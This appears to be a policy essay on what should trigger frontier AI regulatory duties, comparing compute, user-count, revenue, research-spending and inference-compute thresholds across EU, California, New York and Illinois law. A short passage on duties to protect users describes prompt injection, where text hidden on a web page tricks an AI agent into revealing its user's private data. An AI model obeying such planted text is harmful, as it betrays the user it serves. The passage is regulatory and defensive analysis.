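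Pistillo argues that the Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but still calls the question open. Ansari goes further, citing Pistillo as having established the point. Even under this broad reading, the Act requires a link to the EU, such as staff who use the system or its output there. A model would not be covered if it and everything it produces stayed in a company's California offices.

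California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The dispute matters less for a model that the company intends to sell in the EU, because the AI Act's Code of Practice calls for developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a company could train a model with ten times the threshold compute, give it only to its own researchers, and argue that passing the threshold created no duties because the model never came within the law's scope.

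### What REACH does about research

The AI Act doesn't define scientific research and development, so Pistillo looks to REACH, which defines it as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than a tonne of a substance a year. The five-year exemption from registration belongs to a separate REACH category for research aimed at products and processes, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant.

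According to the ECHA guidance that Pistillo cites, conditions are controlled if there are measures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. For example, a laboratory might collect the waste and let only qualified staff handle the substance.

Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose. Training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw in the laboratory would count as scientific, and finding a way to use chips more efficiently as product-oriented. Neither test separates the two categories reliably, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale and a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next commercial model.

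The test of scale has a deeper problem when applied to AI. In chemistry, the one-tonne limit restricts how much can escape if the controls fail. Limiting the number of researchers or the length of an experiment gives no such protection with a capable model, because a thief needs only one copy. The requirement for controlled conditions applies much better to AI. A cybersecurity test accidentally left connected to the internet would fail that requirement, however few people were involved and however scientific their purpose.

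### Open-weight release

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a user-count trigger. The count is zero until the developer publishes the weights, and afterwards the developer cannot see who is running copies. Even a perfect count would come too late for the most important duties, which must be carried out before release.

Suppose a developer publishes a model in March and 500 people download it on the first day. In April, tests show that it can break into well-defended networks. The developer deletes the download page, but the 500 copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it. Requiring the developer to secure the weights would no longer keep them from spreading, and requiring more tests would only inform people about a model already in circulation.

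A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, close an attacker's account or add a filter. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control what models do in use and finds that commercial providers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. But these methods only help if whoever runs the model cooperates. Someone with a downloaded copy can run it on a private machine and retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards.

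The same reasoning applies to theft, except that the developer does not choose the date. If a thief copies the weights the day before a planned release, the developer is in much the same position as if it had published them.

Regulators get some warning because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In AISI's internal tests of cyber abilities in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, although AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability. If the lag stays at several months, models that anyone can download could reach in 2027 the abilities that AISI measured in December 2026. Regulators can thus use tests on closed models to learn what to look for in open-weight models before developers publish them.

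A compute threshold would take effect before an open-weight release only if the model is large enough. A small model trained on a large one's outputs can fall below the threshold, and the harm from publishing it is just as permanent.

### Whether capability tests could replace compute

The fourth premise is true, but a quantity that is known in time can still be a poor indicator of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a compute threshold only as a filter for further scrutiny.

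Exempting a dangerous small model is a worse error than making a company test a harmless large one. Tests will show that the large model is harmless, and the company will have wasted some money. But nobody has to test the small model, so the regulator may not find out that it is dangerous until someone misuses it.

When Governor Newsom discussed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. A law could do this by basing duties on a model's test score, and it would then cover a dangerous model of any size.

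A trigger based on a model's test results would come too late for at least one duty, securing the developer's computers against theft. Thieves can steal a model while it is still in training. Testing unfinished versions shortens the delay, but developers have to secure their computers before the first version worth stealing exists. The trigger for that duty therefore has to be a forecast, and compute is the easiest thing to forecast.

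A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, since a model that could break into a network may fail the test if the testers give it poor tools or too few attempts. Ansari notes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when software gives it tools and a lasting memory, so a score for the model alone may be a poor guide to what a determined user could do with it. The developer also has a reason not to test the model very hard if a high score brings expensive duties.

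Tests also cover only dangers someone has already thought of. A compute threshold at least draws attention to a very large model without anyone having to guess what it might do.

### What it would cost to test every model

The Transformer essay objects to dropping compute thresholds mainly because of the expense, for which it gives no figures. It argues that without a filter, every new model would need slow and costly tests, which would be a "death knell" for many start-ups and would mostly be run on models that were never likely to be dangerous.

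The cost depends a great deal on how thorough the first test has to be. Suppose developers release 5,000 general-purpose models a year, including modified versions of older ones, and 30 of them pass the compute threshold. Suppose also that a full assessment costs €200,000 and a quick automated test costs €1,000. These are invented figures, but they allow a comparison of three rules:

| Rule | Quick tests | Full assessments | Total cost |
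|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every model fully | none | 5,000 | €1 billion |
| Assess only models above a compute threshold | none | 30 | €6 million |
| Test every model quickly, then fully assess the top 2% | 5,000 | 100 | €25 million |

The essay's objection is convincing against the first rule. The third rule costs about four times as much as the compute filter but could catch small models that the filter misses. Its weakness is that a dangerous model that does badly on the quick test would escape the full assessment.

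Cyber tests suggest that an existing test can be cheap to run. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Building a test is more expensive. AISI developed its hardest network in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and it will need a harder one now that two models have solved it. A public institute can spread that expense over every model it tests, but a start-up that had to build its own test could not. Testing for other dangers may cost far more per model. To find out whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, researchers may need volunteers and weeks of supervised laboratory work.

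The burden would also be proportionally heavier for small projects. An assessment that costs €200,000 adds 0.2% to the budget of a developer that spends €100 million on training. For a firm that spent €20,000 adapting an open-weight model, it costs ten times as much as the project. Firms that adapt the same model could perhaps share test results, as registrants of the same substance do under REACH. But further training can change what a model does, so results for the original may not hold for the adapted version.

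A cheaper option is to keep the compute filter and test a random sample of the models below it. Full assessments of 50 such models would cost €10 million on the same assumptions. If they found no dangerous models, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the models below the filter were dangerous. Up to 300 of 5,000 models could still be dangerous, so a sample of this size could reveal a badly wrong threshold but not establish that a threshold was safe.

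## Matching each duty to the trigger that suits it

A law can use more than one trigger. It might require a developer to guard a model against theft if the compute it plans to use passes a threshold, and to check the model for bias once enough people use it. South Korea's AI Basic Act already has duties triggered by compute and by number of users, although the number of users only affects who needs a local representative.

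The California report supports this approach. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. A law that aims to protect start-ups can exempt small firms by headcount or revenue. Thresholds based on test results suit laws against misuse, and thresholds based on impact suit laws about harm from wide adoption.

They say that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone, and that if used at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. They also warn against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. They find test results and observed impact more promising, but think both have practical problems. Developers may lack user figures, so governments may first need to monitor the market, for example through the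 monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose.

The California group received over 60 responses to its draft. Respondents who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that they have significant flaws. The final version advises lawmakers to make sure they can replace a metric as well as change its value.

### Four models and the rules that catch them

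Four hypothetical models show how much the choice of rule matters. One company has trained an advanced model but not released it. A second company sells a slightly smaller model to the public. A third runs a companion chatbot on its own small model, and a university laboratory has built a research model. All the users are in the EU. "Either" means a model passes the compute threshold or a user threshold, and "both" means it passes the compute threshold and a user threshold.

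| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Monthly users | Compute above 10^25 | At least 45 million users | At least 10 million users | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | 5 × 10^26 | 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Released | 3 × 10^26 | 150 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companion | 10^24 | 40 million | No | No | Yes | Only with the 10 million figure | No |
| Research | 10^23 | 2,000 | No | No | No | No | No |

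The compute rule does not cover the companion model, which has 40 million users and may affect some of them strongly. The rule based on 45 million users misses it by 5 million. Lowering that threshold to 10 million would cover it, but no user threshold can cover the unreleased model, even though a thief could already steal its weights.

If a duty applies only when both conditions are met, it covers only the released model. This is the cheapest rule and the worst for safety, because it exempts both a very capable model with no users and a very popular model with modest abilities.

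The "either" rule with the lower user threshold covers three of the four models, but it gives them all the same duties. The companion firm would have to secure its weights against foreign governments, even though a thief could probably download another model just as capable. The developer of the unreleased model would have to audit its effect on voters, although no voters have access to it.

None of the rules covers the research model. That is the right result if it is an ordinary language model for 2,000 linguists, but it might be dangerous if it designs proteins. To find out, a regulator that relies on general thresholds would need random testing or a special rule, like the old US threshold for models trained on biological data.

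### Sorting duties by when they must begin

The "either" rule causes trouble because it treats the duties as a package. Lawmakers can instead ask when the developer must start work on each duty, and base that duty's trigger on a quantity the developer will know by then.

State and international frameworks for advanced AI already agree a fair amount about duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all of them require developers to protect their weights and systems against unauthorised access. Many also require incident reports. The frameworks differ more on what they govern.

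Weight security and tests for dangerous abilities both have to start before release, so compute is the quantity to use for them.

Bias audits can wait a little, since the developer can retrain a biased model. Giving researchers access to usage data makes sense only once people use the model, so a late determination time does no harm for that duty.

Incident reporting is harder to place because it covers two kinds of event. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither duty depends on users, which is sensible because an incident can happen inside the company.

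The companion firm has no duty to report under this law because its model is below the compute threshold. Even if the model were above it, the firm would not have to report that a teenager had stopped seeing friends because of its chatbot, since the definition of a critical incident covers matters such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. A duty to report that kind of harm needs its own definition and a trigger based on user numbers.

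California's definition also leaves a gap in the duties triggered by compute, because it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury. When the model is unreleased, the authorities most need to hear about the theft itself, while there is still time to warn likely targets.

For harm to users, Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a short, tightly defined list of events that developers must report and users may report voluntarily. They admit that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Most of a company's costs for incident reporting arise only when something goes wrong, so a law could reasonably set a lower user threshold for incident reports than for a yearly audit.

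Reach should also trigger the duty to protect users from attacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe attacks in which text hidden on a web page tricks an AI agent into revealing its user's private data. Such an attack can do enormous damage through a widely used model even if the model has no dangerous abilities. The unreleased model therefore needs protection from theft, the companion model needs protection from manipulation, and the released model needs protection from both.

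With 10 million users as the figure for reach, the assignment looks like this:

| Duty | When it must start | Trigger | Models that owe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Before there is a version worth stealing | Planned training compute | Unreleased, released |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | During training, before internal use or release | Training compute, plus a random sample of smaller models | Unreleased, released, any model in the sample |
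| Reporting theft and loss of control | As soon as the weights exist | Training compute | Unreleased, released |
| Auditing for bias | Soon after the model has a large audience | Users | Released, companion |
| Giving researchers access to data | Once there is use to study | Users | Released, companion |
| Reporting harm to users | At launch or soon after | Users, with a lower figure | Released, companion |

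Safeguards against misuse are not in the table because they depend on what the tests find.

Under the "either" rule, all six duties would apply to each of three models, for a total of 18. Matching each duty to its trigger reduces the total to 12, not counting the random sample. It removes the six that would have achieved least, such as the audit of the unreleased model's effect on voters.

### One switch or several steps

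Tonnage bands raise a company's duties in steps, while the EU's compute threshold mostly works as a single switch. For duties that depend on users, steps have a good economic basis. Assume again that fixing a fault saves each user 10 cents, so that a €2 million test breaks even at 20 million users. By the same arithmetic:

- a €100,000 test breaks even at 1 million users;
- a €10 million audit breaks even at 100 million users.

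A law could therefore require the cheap test at 1 million users, the second test at 20 million and the full audit at 100 million. The companion firm would have to meet the first two requirements, and the developer of the released model would have to meet all three.

Steps also reduce the incentive to stay small. If all three duties began at 20 million users, a company that grew from 19 million to 21 million would face €12.1 million in costs. With steps, it would face an extra €2 million. A mistake in the count matters less for the same reason. However, steps leave three figures to argue about, and the 10 cents is a guess. The right figure would differ from one harm to another.

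Weight security is poorly suited to gradual steps, because a copy stolen while security is half-built works as well as one stolen later. A regulator could ask for a simple notification at 10^25 FLOP and full protection at 10^26, but the protection has to be complete by the point where theft becomes dangerous.

Some steps should also be reversible. User counts can fall, as a chemical company's yearly tonnage can, and a companion app that drops from 40 million users to 400,000 no longer needs the same audits. The compute used to train a model never falls, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 stays above a fixed threshold even after much better models have made it ordinary.

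### Revenue in California, New York and Illinois

California's law has two steps, each using a different quantity. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must report critical incidents, publish basic facts about each new model upon release, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it becomes a "large frontier developer". It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of those risks. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

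New York has adopted the same test. Its RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue figure. According to Davis Polk, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 for the first step, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

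Illinois followed in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar law that also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year.

Revenue is a very practical trigger. A company knows the figure soon after the year ends, accountants agree fairly well on how to measure it, and tax authorities can check it. It is also a decent guide to which companies can pay for an auditor, so it suits the Illinois duty well.

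Revenue is a much worse measure of exposure. If the companion firm charged each of its 40 million users a dollar a month, it would earn $480 million a year and stay below the threshold. A company that sold a specialised model to 100 banks for $6 million each would exceed it. *More on SB 53* adds that the law counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. Two firms could therefore train identical models and owe different duties because one earns more from unrelated businesses.

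The more serious problem is that last year's sales are a poor basis for deciding who must guard an unreleased model against theft. Suppose a start-up trains a model with $3 billion from investors and has never sold anything. It passes the compute threshold but has no revenue, so California doesn't require it to publish a plan for securing the weights. If it releases the model and earns $2 billion in the first year, the larger duties begin the following January.

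The revenue threshold partly reflects political bargaining. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments made to address opposition raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The law requires the department to consider, among other things, much the same three practical tests as the California report proposed. Revenue passes all three, so the department will have to look at the law's purpose to see what is wrong with using revenue as a trigger.

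### Company-wide research spending

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. This trigger would cover the well-funded start-up, and its duties would begin before training, because it could not plausibly train its model without planning to spend that much.

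The main argument for regulating companies rather than models is that companies change more slowly. A rule about models has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain them. A rule about companies can instead require each covered developer to regularly disclose what new abilities it has found in any model it is training, storing or selling.

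A duty on the whole company can also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method that would let a rival state build powerful models, or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other knows something about biological weapons.

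However, the trigger does not cover the companion firm. By Heim and Koessler's estimates, training a model with 10^24 FLOP costs well under $1 million, so a company could serve 40 million people while spending a tiny fraction of $1 billion on research. If the developer of the released model had also made the companion, its duties could extend to both, but an independent start-up would have no duties under this trigger.

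One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan address is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this tactic would be obvious with only a handful of firms at the frontier. That seems right. California's law also treats affiliated companies as one when it adds up their revenue.

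The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small firms. They think rules for the biggest developers would still be necessary, but concede that they have no very good answer for the rest. Another weakness is that their sample wording counts only research with the express or foreseeable aim of producing broad abilities comparable to human thinking, so a company's lawyers could argue that much of its budget goes on something narrower.

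Research spending is a better trigger than revenue for duties inside the company, such as vetting staff and protecting secrets. It does not measure how many people a model reaches, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not present it as a substitute for a measure that does.

### Served inference compute

Another candidate is served inference compute, the total computation a company uses to run a model. It covers all requests, so it grows with use. It differs from the extra computation that helps a model reason through a single hard question, which affects what the model can do.

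Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, each needing about two operations per token. Suppose it has 100 million users who each make 10 requests a day and get replies of 1,000 tokens:

- one reply: 2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP
- one day: 2 × 10^14 × 10^9 requests = 2 × 10^23 FLOP
- one year: 2 × 10^23 × 365 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about seven times the EU's threshold for training. The true figure would be higher, because the model also processes what users write.

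Ansari finds that the EU and US compute thresholds do not address inference, and neither does the UK's emerging code of practice. A trigger based on inference would capture heavy use, which a count of monthly users misses. It would also solve much of the API problem, because the developer processes every token even when it can't see an app's users. It would avoid double counting too, because each request runs once.

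Served inference compute can capture even an unreleased model, because a company that has thousands of copies working on its own research uses a lot of computation even without outside users. It might therefore be a good trigger for a duty to monitor internal deployment, though it would come too late for a duty to secure the model's weights.

As a measure of exposure it has a serious bias towards large models and automated work. Here are three invented services:

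| | General assistant | Companion | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 40 million | 50,000 |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per user per day | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Total tokens per day | 1 trillion | 200 billion | 500 billion |
| FLOP per year | 7.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The assistant has two and a half times as many users as the companion but uses 50 times as much computation. The coding agent has 1/800 as many users as the companion but uses 25 times as much computation. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP a year would cover the assistant and the coding agent, which do office work, but not the companion, which lonely people talk to every night.

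Counting tokens instead of operations would remove the effect of model size. The assistant would then be only five times as large as the companion. But the coding agent would still rank above the companion, because most of the agent's tokens are code that no human reads. Inference measures how much work a model does, which may be more useful for risks from autonomous agents. For bias or emotional dependence, the number of people using the model is more useful.

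The figure would be fairly easy to check where models run in large data centres because, as Ansari points out, the companies that rent out chips for training also handle inference. Monitoring individual requests raises greater privacy problems than monitoring a training run, but a yearly total would not require anyone to read the requests. The total would not include models that run on people's own phones.

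The distinction between training and inference may not last either. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what a regulator should do if models keep learning after release. If all the computation used to run such a model counted as training, the general assistant would exceed the EU threshold within 50 days, however little compute its developer had used beforehand.

### Objections to combining triggers

More triggers mean more law to understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that even a single compute threshold could mean different things in different states if each sets its own rules for things like synthetic data and failed training runs. Triggers based on user counts would add disputes about who is a user.

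Most companies would still find it easy to tell whether either trigger applies to them. The university laboratory, with 2,000 users and 10^23 FLOP, can see at once that it is far below every threshold in the table. Röttger and colleagues want their reporting threshold to let most companies know their status without much analysis, and a lawmaker can apply the same principle to both triggers. The three state laws also show that legislators can copy one another's definitions, although Illinois has already added a duty that California and New York lack.

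Gaming is a better objection, and its strength depends on how a law combines its triggers. Suppose a company that tries to evade a threshold has a 20% chance of success, independent of whether it evades the other. If the law applies only to companies that meet both thresholds, the company escapes by evading either one, with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If meeting either threshold is enough, the company has to evade both, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If each duty is matched to one threshold, the chance of escaping any one duty is 20%, but a company that understates its compute still owes the duties triggered by its number of users.

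Combining triggers makes evasion easier only when a law requires both to be met, as California's does for its larger duties. A rule that applies when either trigger is met is the hardest to evade, so a legislature that expected widespread cheating might choose it even though it would impose some pointless duties. Tighter counting rules would help any of these designs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could keep substantial parts of their work away from regulators if they were allowed to leave repeated computations and discarded branches of training out of the count.

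The hardest objection to answer, which Röttger and colleagues also raise, is that two kinds of expertise are needed. The choice of agency can make this problem worse. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator. Neither agency is an obvious choice for assessing a companion chatbot.

One reply is to divide the work. The European Commission already has officials who read social networks' risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. They could take on the duties triggered by user numbers, while the AI Office keeps those triggered by compute. The developer of the released model would then have to deal with two teams, which is inconvenient but familiar to a company of that size. Money is easier to find than expertise, and New York, for example, will charge large developers part of the cost of running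 its law.

A government that cannot staff both kinds of duty at once could begin with the duties triggered by compute, because a stolen or published model cannot be recovered. It could spend the first year collecting user figures without attaching duties to them, which would give it some evidence for choosing between a threshold of 10 million users and one of 45 million.
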